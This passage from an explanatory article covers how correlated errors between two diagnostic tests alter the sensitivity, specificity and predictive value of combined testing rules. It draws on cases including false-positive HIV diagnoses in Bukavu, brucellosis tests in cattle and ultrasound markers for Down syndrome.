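The accuracy of each test fixes how many infected fish it detects in total. If 6 more infected fish than predicted are positive on both tests, then 6 fewer must be positive on PCR alone, 6 fewer on the antibody test alone, and 6 more negative on both. All four counts change by the same amount. As a share of the 176 infected fish, that amount is 0.035, which statisticians call the conditional covariance.

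Let cov(+) be the conditional covariance among people with the condition and cov(−) the one among people without it. For tests 1 and 2, the AND rule then has:

- sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + cov(+)
- false positive rate = (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + cov(−)

The OR rule has:

- sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) + cov(+)]
- specificity = Sp1 × Sp2 + cov(−)

These formulas become the standard ones for independent errors when both covariances are zero. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the probability of every pair of results in this form and credits the form to P. M. Vacek's *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1985).

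The two covariances can differ because tests may miss the same cases for one reason and raise the same false alarms for another. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, studied two blood tests and a faecal PCR test for paratuberculosis, a gut infection, in sheep. The model that best fitted their data included dependence between the two blood tests in infected sheep and among all three tests in uninfected sheep. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) allows both covariances to vary from study to study.

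Each covariance has limits. Two tests cannot jointly detect more cases than the less sensitive one detects alone, so cov(+) can be at most

min(Se1, Se2) − Se1 × Se2.

None of the four combinations of results can contain fewer than zero people, so the lowest possible cov(+) is −(1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) or −Se1 × Se2, whichever is closer to zero. Replacing each sensitivity with the same test's specificity gives the limits for cov(−).

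The size of a covariance is hard to judge by itself because its possible range depends on the accuracy of the tests. Li and Liu (2019), in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, convert it into a correlation:

ρ(+) = cov(+) / √[Se1 × (1 − Se1) × Se2 × (1 − Se2)]

The formula for ρ(−) uses specificities instead of sensitivities. If two tests have the same sensitivity, ρ(+) equals their kappa calculated only among people with the condition. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Gardner, Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the general relationship between kappa and the conditional covariance.

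For the infected salmon, the covariance of 0.035 corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. This covariance is about three-fifths of the largest value possible for these tests, and it triples the number of infected fish that both tests miss, although the manual calls it small. Among the uninfected fish, the covariance is −0.001, but even if the true correlation were 0.1, a sample of this size would contain no double false positives about one time in ten.

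### The direction of the error

Positive dependence between two tests makes the AND rule less specific but more sensitive than independence predicts, and makes the OR rule less sensitive but more specific. Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues drew attention to the lower specificity of the AND rule and the lower sensitivity of the OR rule. These changes are the more troublesome ones because doctors choose the AND rule for its specificity and the OR rule for its sensitivity. Anyone who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate how much the AND rule raises specificity and lowers sensitivity, and how much the OR rule raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

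The two tests with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity illustrate all four changes.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, sensitivity | 81% | 85.5% |
| AND rule, specificity | 99.75% | 97.4% |
| OR rule, sensitivity | 99% | 94.5% |
| OR rule, specificity | 90.25% | 92.6% |

*Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect on sensitivity with two imaginary tuberculosis tests that each detect half of all cases. If the tests are independent, the AND rule finds 25% of cases and the OR rule finds 75%. If the features that the tests detect tend to occur in the same patients, the AND rule finds 41% in this example and the OR rule finds 59%. In survey data that the paper also reports, 42% of people with tuberculosis had symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible in their sputum under a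 microscope. If the two were independent, about 17% would have had both, but 22% did.

Dependence between two tests among people with the condition can therefore be useful. Kendall and colleagues suggest screening with a tongue swab and confirming with a sputum test. Both tests detect the same bacteria in the airways, so the sputum test would confirm most of the cases that the swab finds. The ideal pair for an AND rule would detect the same cases and raise false alarms in different people. The ideal pair for an OR rule would miss different cases and raise false alarms in the same people.

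Compared with one test alone, an AND rule with independent errors lowers the false positive rate by 4.75 percentage points and sensitivity by 9 points. If two equally accurate tests have the same correlation among people with and without the condition, a correlation of 0.5 halves both reductions, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth of each. Because both shrink by the same proportion, the second test avoids 52 false alarms for every additional case it misses, whatever the correlation, if 1% of people have the condition. If the correlation of 0.5 exists only among people without the condition, the reduction in false positives halves but the loss of sensitivity stays the same, so the second test avoids only 26 false alarms per additional missed case.

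### A worked example at 1% prevalence

Correlated errors change the PPV much more than they change the pair's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 100,000 people take the same two tests and 1,000 of them have the condition. The first test alone has a PPV of 15%, as test A did at this prevalence. If the errors are independent, the AND rule leaves 810 true positives and about 250 false positives, which raises the PPV to 77%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the rule leaves 855 true positives and about 2,600 false positives, for a PPV of 25%.

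| Correlation in both groups | Joint false positive rate | Sensitivity of the AND rule | PPV of the AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 81.0% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 81.9% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 83.3% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 85.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 15% |

A correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would consider negligible, nearly triples the joint false positive rate. With that correlation, the chance of disease after two positive results is only slightly above 50%.

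Nearly all of this loss comes from correlated errors among people without the condition. If the correlation of 0.5 applied only to them, the PPV would be 24%. If it applied only to people with the condition, the PPV would be 78%, slightly higher than under independence. A study that measured how often the tests detect the same cases, but not how often they give the same false positives, would miss the correlation that most affects the PPV.

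### Why rare errors are so exposed

If two tests have the same false positive rate f, their joint false positive rate is

f² + ρ(−) × f × (1 − f).

The first term is the prediction under independence, and it shrinks with the square of f. The second term comes from correlation and shrinks only roughly in proportion to f, so it grows relative to the first as the tests become more specific.

| False positive rate of each test | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if the correlation is 0.1 | Ratio |
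|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 2.9 |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 5.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 101 |

Both tests already detect most real cases together, so the same correlation changes joint detection very little. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the sensitivity of the AND rule only from 81% to 81.9%. But the OR rule depends on joint misses being rare, and the same correlation raises them from 1% of real cases to 1.9%.

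A small group of unusual people can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that 1 healthy person in 200 has a trait that always turns both tests positive, and that the tests err independently in everyone else. If each test still has an overall false positive rate of 5%, the joint rate is 0.7% and the correlation is just under 0.1. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) shows that when a trait divides people into two groups, the covariance depends on the product of the two tests' changes in accuracy between the groups. If the trait affects only one test, the covariance is zero, however large the effect.

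In serial testing, positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative, as Pokharel, White and colleagues explain in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (2022). It also makes the second test more likely to repeat a false positive from the first. If both tests have a false positive rate of f, the chance of a repeat is f + ρ(−) × (1 − f), where ρ(−) is the correlation between the tests among uninfected people. In the worked example, this chance is 5% if the tests are independent, 14.5% if the correlation is 0.1, and 52.5% if it is 0.5.

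By the same formula, the 20% carry-over in Eaton and colleagues' HIV model is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. It raises the chance of a repeated false positive from 2% to 21.6% at both the second and third tests.

Pokharel and colleagues assume that test errors are independent in their main results for COVID-19, although they explore dependence separately. They consider a rapid test with a specificity of 97% and a PCR test with a specificity of 98%. If 100,000 people, 20% of them infected, take the rapid test and PCR must confirm every positive, their model gives 48 false positives. If the two tests' results had a correlation of 0.1 among uninfected people, there would be about 240.

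When two tests have very different specificities, correlated errors can greatly increase false diagnoses even if the correlation is small. Kendall and colleagues imagine screening for tuberculosis with a chest X-ray that has a specificity of 80% and confirming positives with a molecular test that has a specificity of 99%. Of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, 10 are positive on the molecular test. If the errors were independent, 2 of those 10 would also have an abnormal X-ray. In their example, 5 do, because an old, resolved infection can affect both tests. This makes false diagnoses two and a half times as common, yet the correlation is only 0.08. If all 10 had abnormal X-rays, the correlation would reach its maximum of about 0.2. A low correlation may therefore be a large share of the maximum for that pair, so it is safer to calculate the joint false positive rate directly.

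### Thyroid tests

*Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) shows the same effects in real patients. The study measured hormones in 441 people with normal thyroid function and 112 with an underactive thyroid. One pair of tests measured the total amount of the hormone triiodothyronine and the amount circulating freely in the blood. Each test had a specificity of about 95%, and their sensitivities were 67% and 78%.

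| | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, sensitivity | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| AND rule, specificity | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| OR rule, sensitivity | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| OR rule, specificity | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Both sensitivities differed from the independence predictions by about 10 percentage points, in the direction expected from positive dependence. The specificity of the AND rule was only about 1 point lower than predicted, but this more than halved its PPV. With 81 healthy people for every patient, the researchers calculated a PPV of 73.5% under independence and 35.1% from the observed results. The observed specificity means that about 6 of the 441 healthy people tested positive on both tests, where independence predicts about 1. With so few events, the 95% interval for the PPV is wide, from 22.6% to 62.4%, but all of it is below the prediction.

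The two hormone readings had a correlation of only 0.28 in healthy people. Chiecchio and colleagues also tried a mathematical model that included this correlation, and it predicted a PPV of 51%. They attribute the remaining gap to false positives coming from extreme readings, which a correlation averaged over all healthy people does not describe well. The 0.28 is also a correlation between the readings themselves, not between positive and negative results as in the formulas above.

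As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest rejecting independence when the correlation between readings exceeds 0.3 or when a test's sensitivity or specificity is below 95%. Under this rule, independence would be acceptable for this pair's false positives, since their correlation is 0.28 and the tests' specificities are 95.0% and 95.1%. The rule may suit sensitivity and specificity, but it is too lenient for the PPV of a test for a rare condition.

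### When another test adds nothing

As the correlation approaches 1, the second test increasingly repeats the first test's false positives and missed cases. At a correlation of 1, the AND rule, the OR rule and either test alone give identical results. In the worked example, the PPV is then back at 15%, and the clinic has paid for a second test that adds no information.

Such a complete match requires two equally accurate tests. If their accuracies differ, the strongest possible dependence can make the pair worse than the better test alone. With both covariances at their upper limits, the earlier tests A (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) and B (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) give 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity under the AND rule, and 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity under the OR rule. Test A alone is at least as good as either combination on both measures.

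A second positive result can lower the probability that a patient has the disease. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the AND rule usually raises the PPV but may fail to do so if the tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between people with and without the disease. Suppose the equally accurate tests in the worked example always share their false positives but miss cases independently. The second test then removes none of the false positives and a tenth of the true positives, so the PPV falls from 15% to 14%.

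Repeating a test does not overcome shared errors. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that even if one positive result is very weak evidence of a rare disease, repeated tests eventually give an accurate diagnosis, provided they remain conditionally independent. But if 1 healthy person in 200 always tests positive, no number of repeats can rule out the disease in these people. If the disease affects 1% of the population, the PPV of an AND rule then cannot exceed 67%.

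Different tests can also have correlated errors. A second example in the epiR manual uses three tests for *Brucella suis*, a bacterial infection, in dogs, with specificities of 89.5%, 90.5% and 91.5%. If the tests were independent, the OR rule for all three would have a specificity of 74.1%, but the example's covariances raise it to 87.3%. They also imply that 6.9% of uninfected dogs test positive on all three tests, about 80 times the 0.08% expected under independence. The manual gives the specificity of the three-test AND rule as 100%, but the correct value from these figures is about 93%.

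### Negative dependence

Negative dependence reverses all of these effects. It makes the AND rule more specific and less sensitive than it would be if the errors were independent, and the OR rule more sensitive and less specific.

Negative correlation can arise when two tests detect different stages of the same illness. Böttcher and colleagues use the example of a PCR test for the COVID-19 virus and a test for antibodies against it. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may be gone and the PCR test negative. Suppose researchers want to find everyone infected in the past three months, and PCR detects 30% of them and the antibody test 60%. If the two results were independent among infected people, the AND rule would find 18% of them and the OR rule 72%. If only 5% of infected people test positive on both, the AND rule finds 5% and the OR rule 85%. The OR rule then suits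 this pair much better than the independence formula suggests, and the AND rule is a poor choice because it misses 95% of infected people.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two tests always disagree. The OR rule then finds every case but clears nobody, and the AND rule clears every healthy person but finds no cases. Two accurate tests cannot always disagree, because each is right about most people. For the pair in the worked example, the correlation cannot fall below −0.11 among people with the condition or −0.05 among people without it.

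Dendukuri and Joseph restrict both covariances to zero or above in their main model because positive dependence is more common in practice. Negative dependence can also do little to improve the specificity of an AND rule. Among 100,000 healthy people, two independent tests, each with a specificity of 95%, produce 250 double false positives. Negative dependence can remove at most those 250, while positive dependence can add up to 4,750 more.

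## Why different tests make the same mistakes

In the first five months of 2006, nurse counsellors from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) tested 2,864 people for HIV in Bukavu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave everyone two rapid antibody tests, Determine and Uni-Gold. Both tests were positive for 365 people, which was enough for a diagnosis under the two-test rule then in use.

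MSF had reason to doubt that rule. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* (Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien, 2013) describes how staff in Bukavu noticed in 2004 that six HIV patients had unusually high counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. All six were negative when retested. Closer supervision of the counsellors did not end the false positives, so MSF began to check double positives with a further test. *The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* (Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues, 2009) reports Western blot results for 229 of the double positives from 2006. The blot failed to confirm 24 of them (10.5%).

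### More false positives than independence predicts

If 10.5% of all 365 double positives were false, the two-test rule would have misdiagnosed about 38 people. Two tests with independent errors and a specificity of 98%, WHO's minimum, would both be wrong for about 1 of the roughly 2,540 clients who did not have HIV (2,540 × 0.02 × 0.02).

The figure of 38 is an extrapolation, because practical constraints limited the blots to 229 samples, which were not chosen at random. It is supported by a larger count from a simpler confirmatory test that MSF also used, the Orgenics ImmunoComb, which failed to confirm 34 of 330 double positives (10.3%), according to Shanks and colleagues.

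About 1.5% of the uninfected clients therefore tested positive on both tests. Independent errors could produce that many only if each test had a false positive rate of about 12%. If each test's rate was 2%, a person with a false positive on one test had about a 75% chance of one on the other. If the rate was 5%, the chance was 30%. Both chances are above the 20% carry-over that Eaton and colleagues assumed in their HIV model.

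Klarkowski and colleagues put the PPV of two positive tests at 89.6% in Bukavu, where 11.4% of clients had HIV. If the tests were equally accurate elsewhere, the PPV would be 77.8% at a prevalence of 5% and 57.6% at 2%. At those two prevalences, two positive results from independent tests with 98% specificity would have PPVs of about 99% and 98%.

Many of the false positives showed a weaker reaction than the true ones. Counsellors and laboratory staff had recorded whether each test line was normal or faint, and all 17 samples with a faint line on either test were among the 24. The researchers recommend that programmes without a confirmatory test repeat faint results and treat them as indeterminate if the line is still faint. They make an exception for blood donors, because passing on infected blood is worse than discarding a safe donation. Setting aside faint results would not have removed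 every false positive, because the blot also failed to confirm 7 of the 212 samples with two normal lines, which corresponds to about 11 people among the 365.

Half of the 24 unconfirmed samples reacted only to gp41 on the blot. Several rapid tests use this envelope protein as an antigen to capture antibodies on the strip, so someone whose antibodies bind to gp41 for a reason unrelated to HIV can be positive on two brands of test. The blot and the ImmunoComb also detect antibodies, but they can show that the reaction is to gp41 alone.

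The other 12 samples produced no bands on the blot, so gp41 may explain only half of the errors. Klarkowski and colleagues suggest that frequent infections in a region with many displaced people could produce antibodies that react with many things, but their study could not test this.

MSF could not follow up the 24 people or test them for viral RNA, so some may have been in the first weeks of a real infection. The researchers think this is unlikely for most of them. A lone gp41 band does not fit early infection. A faint line on Determine does not fit it either, because in MSF's experience Determine detects lower levels of antibody than Uni-Gold. At least one of these arguments applies to 13 of the 24 samples. Even if the other 11 people were all newly infected, 13 false positives out of 229 would correspond to about 21 among the 365, or about 20 times the number expected from independent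 errors.

Other programmes had very different results. In Ethiopia, MSF used the same two rapid tests and found 29 false positives among 407 double positives (7.1%). In Burundi, it paired Determine with another test and found none among 43 double positives, though a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to 8%. *Potential for false-positive HIV test results using rapid HIV testing algorithms* (Audu, Okoye and colleagues, 2015) reports that of 2,228 patients in Lagos, Nigeria, whom rapid tests had identified as positive, only 13 (0.6%) did not have HIV. The share of positives that are false also depends on prevalence, but prevalence alone could explain the gap between Lagos and Bukavu only if about 70% of the people tested in Lagos had HIV. *A Commitment to HIV Diagnostic Accuracy*, a commentary on a multi-site evaluation in sub-Saharan Africa, also reports that using rapid tests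 in series largely eliminated wrong diagnoses, except at certain locations and for certain tests.

### Another infection that sets off several tests

Veterinary researchers have traced some shared false positives in cattle tests for brucellosis to the bacterium *Yersinia enterocolitica* O:9. Programmes to eradicate brucellosis test cattle for antibodies and commonly cull only those that are positive on both the rose bengal test and the complement fixation test. But *Yersinia enterocolitica* O:9 has surface molecules that resemble those of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, so antibodies against *Yersinia* can also react in brucellosis tests.

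Mainar-Jaime, Muñoz and colleagues studied 125 cows from herds that had these false reactions but no brucellosis (*Specificity dependence between serological tests for diagnosing bovine brucellosis in Brucella-free farms*, 2005). They combined the two standard tests and a competitive ELISA, a type of enzyme immunoassay, under the AND rule.

| Pair of tests | Specificity expected if independent | Specificity observed |
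|---|---|---|
| Rose bengal and complement fixation | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Rose bengal and competitive ELISA | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| Complement fixation and competitive ELISA | 99.2% | 96.2% |

The rose bengal test was wrongly positive for 17 of the cows and the complement fixation test for 7. If the errors were independent, about 1 cow would have been wrongly positive on both tests, but 6 were. Requiring a positive rose bengal test as well therefore removed only one of the seven false positives from complement fixation. This overlap is expected because the two tests use the same whole *Brucella* cells as antigen and detect mainly the same class of antibody.

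An indirect ELISA used alone did better than any of the pairs. It was negative for all 125 uninfected cows and positive for 98.9% of 189 cows with confirmed brucellosis. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same blood samples. The indirect ELISA detects antibodies against the same surface molecule as the other tests, but it did better because the researchers could set its cut-off high enough to exclude the false reactions. When two tests share most of their errors, making one good test stricter may work better than adding the other.

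The shared errors would not have shown up in other herds. Mainar-Jaime and colleagues note that in *Brucella*-free cattle without the cross-reactions, every test except the competitive ELISA would have had a specificity of 100%. A vet who evaluated the standard pair only in those herds would have found no false positives, and would have had no warning that both tests can wrongly flag the same animals where *Yersinia* is common.

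### The false positives of 1991

In December 1991, US blood centres reported a surge in donations that falsely tested positive for at least two of three viruses: HIV, hepatitis C and HTLV-I, another human retrovirus. Many of the donors had recently received an influenza vaccine. *Multiple false-positive serologic tests for HIV, HTLV-1, and hepatitis C*, published in JAMA in 1992, describes 10 such donors among 17,941 at one regional centre. Nine of the 10 had been vaccinated, compared with 3 of 30 randomly chosen donors who tested negative.

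Later studies pointed to the test kits as the cause, although the vaccine had been suspected at first. *Multiple unconfirmed-reactive screening tests for viral antibodies among blood donors* (Buffington, Shapiro and colleagues, 1994) surveyed 110 centres that had screened 14 million donations, and found 582 donations with multiple unconfirmed reactions. The rate reached 19.7 per 100,000 donations in the last quarter of 1991, but there had been a smaller rise in the autumn of 1990, and some cases in 1991 came before that year's vaccine was available. Such donations were also 6.8 times as common at centres using one of the two hepatitis C tests on the market as at centres using the other.

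The FDA (1992) tested 64 of the falsely positive samples with different manufacturers' kits. The number of positive results ranged from none to all of the samples, depending on the HIV kit.

*Multiple false reactions in viral antibody screening assays after influenza vaccination* (Simonsen, Buffington and colleagues, 1995) compared 101 affected donors with 191 matched controls. A recent influenza vaccine, a recent acute illness and a history of allergies were all more common among the affected donors. The surge coincided with the use of kits that researchers believed could react to immunoglobulin M, a class of antibody the body makes early in an immune response. After centres replaced the HIV and hepatitis C kits, no similar surge occurred in the next vaccination season, although the number of donations falsely positive for HTLV-I alone nearly doubled. Simonsen and colleagues concluded that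 the kits, rather than the vaccine, were the most likely cause.

The association with vaccination may still have been real. A vaccine or an illness could have raised a donor's immunoglobulin M, but this would have caused false positives on several kits only if those kits all reacted to it. Once most kits no longer reacted to immunoglobulin M, each remaining error affected only one test.

These tests looked for three different viruses, so they could give false positives together without detecting a common viral antigen. To judge whether two tests are likely to share errors, a doctor has to know what each is designed to detect and what else can turn it positive.

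### Specimens, readers and severity

Mislabelled or contaminated specimens also cause shared errors. Counsellors in Bukavu guarded against them by labelling each tube in front of the client and changing gloves between clients.

A person who reads both tests can also make the same mistake twice, for example by counting very faint lines as positive. Someone who has just seen one positive result may be more likely to read the next test as positive. In Ethiopia, MSF's laboratory found and corrected errors in 8 of 395 results (2%) from its counsellors before they led to a wrong diagnosis.

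Repeating the same tests can catch a careless reading, but it does little about a cross-reaction. MSF's laboratory in Bukavu repeated both rapid tests on 330 double-positive samples, using the same tubes of plasma. Its results matched the counsellors' every time, even on which lines were faint, so the repeats removed no false positives. The technicians knew the counsellors' results, which may have contributed to the agreement, but the later blots show that most of the errors were not simple misreadings.

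Statisticians therefore treat repeats of one test differently from results of two tests. *Comparing two binary diagnostic tests with repeated measurements* (Steiner, Danila and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that allows the correlation between two of a person's results to differ depending on whether they come from the same test or different tests, and applies it to rapid malaria tests.

The most general reason different tests miss the same cases is disease severity. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe disease is often easier to detect, so different tests tend to find the same severe cases and miss the same mild ones. They add that other parasites may similarly make false positives more likely on a range of tests.

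### How a hidden factor creates covariance

Mathematically, each of these causes is a factor that varies among people with the same true status and changes the accuracy of both tests.

Take people without the condition, and suppose that a share w of them have the factor. Among those who have it, tests 1 and 2 have false positive rates of a1 and a2. Among those who do not, the rates are b1 and b2. Within each of these two groups, the tests err independently. The overall false positive rates are then:

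- test 1: w × a1 + (1 − w) × b1
- test 2: w × a2 + (1 − w) × b2

The share of people who are positive on both tests is

w × a1 × a2 + (1 − w) × b1 × b2.

The conditional covariance is this joint rate minus the product of the two overall rates. Multiplying out the product and collecting terms leaves

cov(−) = w(1 − w) × (a1 − b1) × (a2 − b2).

Each bracket is how much the factor shifts one test's false positive rate. The same formula gives cov(+) for people with the condition if sensitivities replace the false positive rates.

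A rare factor with a strong effect would produce results close to Bukavu's. Suppose 2% of uninfected people have cross-reacting antibodies, which turn each test positive 90% of the time, and each test has a false positive rate of 0.2% in other uninfected people. Each test's overall false positive rate is then 2%, so both would meet WHO's standard. The covariance between the tests' false positives is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.898 × 0.898, or about 1.6%. Among 2,540 uninfected clients, about 41 would be positive on both tests, and nearly all of them would have the antibodies.

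When the factor is rare, the covariance is almost proportional to w. If only 1% of people had the antibodies, double false positives would fall by half, to about 21. If nobody had them, there would be almost none. The same two tests can therefore share many errors in one country and few in another, as the brucellosis tests did in different herds. The covariance is also zero if everyone has the factor, since it then raises both tests' error rates without making their errors correlated.

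If a factor shifts the two tests in opposite directions, the product of the shifts is negative, and so is the dependence between the tests, as with the PCR and antibody tests for COVID-19.

The formula is consistent with *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies*, which adds that a two-valued factor with a very strong effect on both tests produces the largest possible covariance. Under the formula, that maximum is 0.25, because neither shift can exceed 1 and w(1 − w) is largest, at 0.25, when half of people have the factor.

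Factors with a moderate effect increase shared errors much less. Suppose that half of all patients have severe disease, and that each of two tests detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. Each test then has an overall sensitivity of 80%. If their errors were independent, both tests would miss 4% of patients. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0225, so both miss 6.25%. This is about 1.6 times the rate expected under independence, compared with a fortyfold increase in double false positives in the Bukavu example.

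The 2017 paper's simulations also found small effects from moderate factors, but they tested a different question, which was whether ignoring the dependence between tests biases latent class analysis. This method estimates the accuracy of tests without knowing anyone's true status. The simulated hidden factors had two values, three values or a continuous range. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect. When there was bias, adding a covariance term to the model worked well.

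Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests, four of which shared a hidden factor. Ignoring this dependence biased the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the stated margins of error too often failed to include the true values. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists.

Even unbiased estimates of each test's error rates are not enough to calculate how often both tests are wrong together. In the Bukavu example, a model could estimate each test's specificity at almost exactly 98%, but multiplying the two false positive rates would still predict only 1 of the 41 double false positives.

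### Choosing a second test

The best second test is one that the hidden factor does not affect. Suppose a clinic in the Bukavu example replaces one of its tests with another that has the same false positive rate of 2% but does not react to the troublesome antibodies. The expected number of double false positives falls from 41 to 1.

For HIV, an RNA test is the obvious candidate, because it detects the virus itself. For tuberculosis outside the lungs, *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* separates the tests by what they measure. Culture, microscopy and the Xpert molecular test detect the bacterium. The ADA test, which measures an enzyme, and the examination of cells or tissue detect signs such as inflammation, which other diseases can also cause. Another disease could therefore make two tests for inflammation positive, but it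 would not affect a culture. A different kind of test may also miss different cases, which is a drawback under the AND rule.

Different shared causes call for different changes.

| Shared cause | Change that makes a repeat of the error less likely |
|---|---|
| Antibodies that react with an antigen in both tests | A test that detects the organism rather than antibodies |
| A temporary immune reaction | A kit that does not react to it, or a new sample after it has faded |
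| A mislabelled or contaminated specimen | A new sample |
| A misread result | A different reader who does not know the first result |
| Disease too mild or too recent to detect | A test for an earlier sign of disease, or a new sample later |

A new sample may be taken before a temporary immune reaction has faded. Simonsen and colleagues found that false reactions for HTLV-I and hepatitis C lasted three to six months. In the 1992 study, researchers retested seven donors between 52 and 130 days after vaccination. The HIV and HTLV-I reactions had disappeared in all but one specimen, though four were still positive for hepatitis C. WHO's 14-day wait after inconclusive HIV results may therefore be too short to rule out a false reaction.

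Retesting with similar tests also cannot show how many errors persist. After finding the first six misdiagnosed patients in Bukavu, MSF identified 54 more people with suspect diagnoses and found that 38 were negative, mostly by repeating rapid tests. These people had lived with a false diagnosis for an average of 477 days. Anyone whose antibodies still cross-reacted would have tested positive again and stayed on the register.

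RNA tests and Western blots are too expensive or impractical for many clinics, so MSF turned to the ImmunoComb, which costs five euros, takes two hours and needs no specialised equipment. Programmes that must rely on rapid antibody tests can instead look for products that do not react to the same HIV-negative specimens. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of such shared reactions from 14 countries, covering 22 rapid tests. In nine of the countries, at least one specimen produced a false positive on two or more products. Three pairs of products shared false reactions in Mali but not in Zambia, and the researchers found no pattern that would let one country rely on another's results.

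Cameroon was one of the 14. In *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026) tried eight products there on 100 HIV-negative samples. One product gave false positives on 4 samples, and another gave a false positive on 1 of those same 4. Independent errors would overlap like this only about 4% of the time, but a single sample is weak evidence. The panel was also small enough that, even if two tests shared false positives as often as those in Bukavu, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no shared false positives.

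The way laboratories select samples may also hide shared errors. To make sure the samples were negative, the laboratory in Cameroon first ran two other HIV tests and excluded anyone who was not clearly negative on both. This removed 25 of 172 people, or 14.5%, in a country where 2.7% of people have HIV. Some of the 25 were probably infected, but others may have had the kind of cross-reacting antibodies that the study was meant to find.

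Cameroon used the results to choose products for the first two positions in its new three-test sequence. It chose OraQuick for the third because of its reputation for high specificity and its practical advantages. OraQuick was not among the eight products in the study, so the results do not show whether it shares false positives with the other two.

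## Measuring shared errors when the true diagnosis is known

To find out whether OraQuick shares false positives with the other two tests in Cameroon's sequence, a laboratory would have to run all three on the same specimens. It would also have to establish who had HIV using a reference standard, the best available method of determining true status. For a pair of tests, such a study counts the four possible combinations of results among people with the condition and the same four among people without it, giving eight counts in total.

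Researchers often collect all eight counts but publish fewer. In *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, Hudak, Welton and colleagues reanalyse 11 studies of two second-trimester ultrasound markers for Down syndrome, a short thigh bone (femur) and a short upper arm bone (humerus). Chromosome analysis supplied the true diagnosis. Every study measured both bones, although three lacked the humerus measurement for some fetuses. Only five studies reported all eight counts.

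Separate accuracy figures for each test don't show how often the tests err together. In one of the five studies, 63 of 588 unaffected fetuses had a short femur and 34 had a short humerus. Given those totals, anywhere from 0 to 34 fetuses could have had both. If the errors were independent, about 4 would have had both, but 23 did.

### Two ultrasound markers for Down syndrome

The other four studies with full counts show the same pattern among unaffected fetuses.

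| Year of study | Unaffected fetuses | Short femur | Short humerus | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 400 | 40 | 25 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 1992 | 588 | 63 | 34 | 3.6 | 23 |
| 1993 | 942 | 44 | 42 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 1994 | 106 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1994 | 500 | 60 | 60 | 7.2 | 31 |

Altogether, 89 fetuses had a false positive on both markers, compared with about 15 expected. A likely explanation is that fetuses that are small for other reasons have short bones in both their arms and legs.

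To combine the studies, Hudak and colleagues measure dependence with an odds ratio, which can take any positive value whatever the tests' accuracy. The conditional covariance is harder to average because its limits depend on that accuracy, which differs between studies. Among unaffected fetuses in the 1992 study, the odds of a short humerus were 23 to 40 for those with a short femur and 11 to 514 for the rest. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 27, whereas independent errors would give 1.

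The joint false positive rate follows from the odds ratio R and the two tests' separate false positive rates, f1 and f2. With S = 1 + (R − 1) × (f1 + f2), it is

[S − √(S² − 4 × R × (R − 1) × f1 × f2)] / [2 × (R − 1)].

For the ultrasound markers, the combined false positive rates are 7.3% for the femur and 5.0% for the humerus, with an odds ratio of 21.8 among unaffected fetuses. The formula gives a joint false positive rate of 2.6%, about seven times the 0.4% expected if the two markers' errors were independent. The odds ratio among affected fetuses was higher, at 61, but with a very wide interval of 16 to 294.

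| | Assuming independence | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, sensitivity | 12% | 28% |
| AND rule, false positive rate | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| OR rule, sensitivity | 58% | 41% |
| OR rule, false positive rate | 12.0% | 9.7% |

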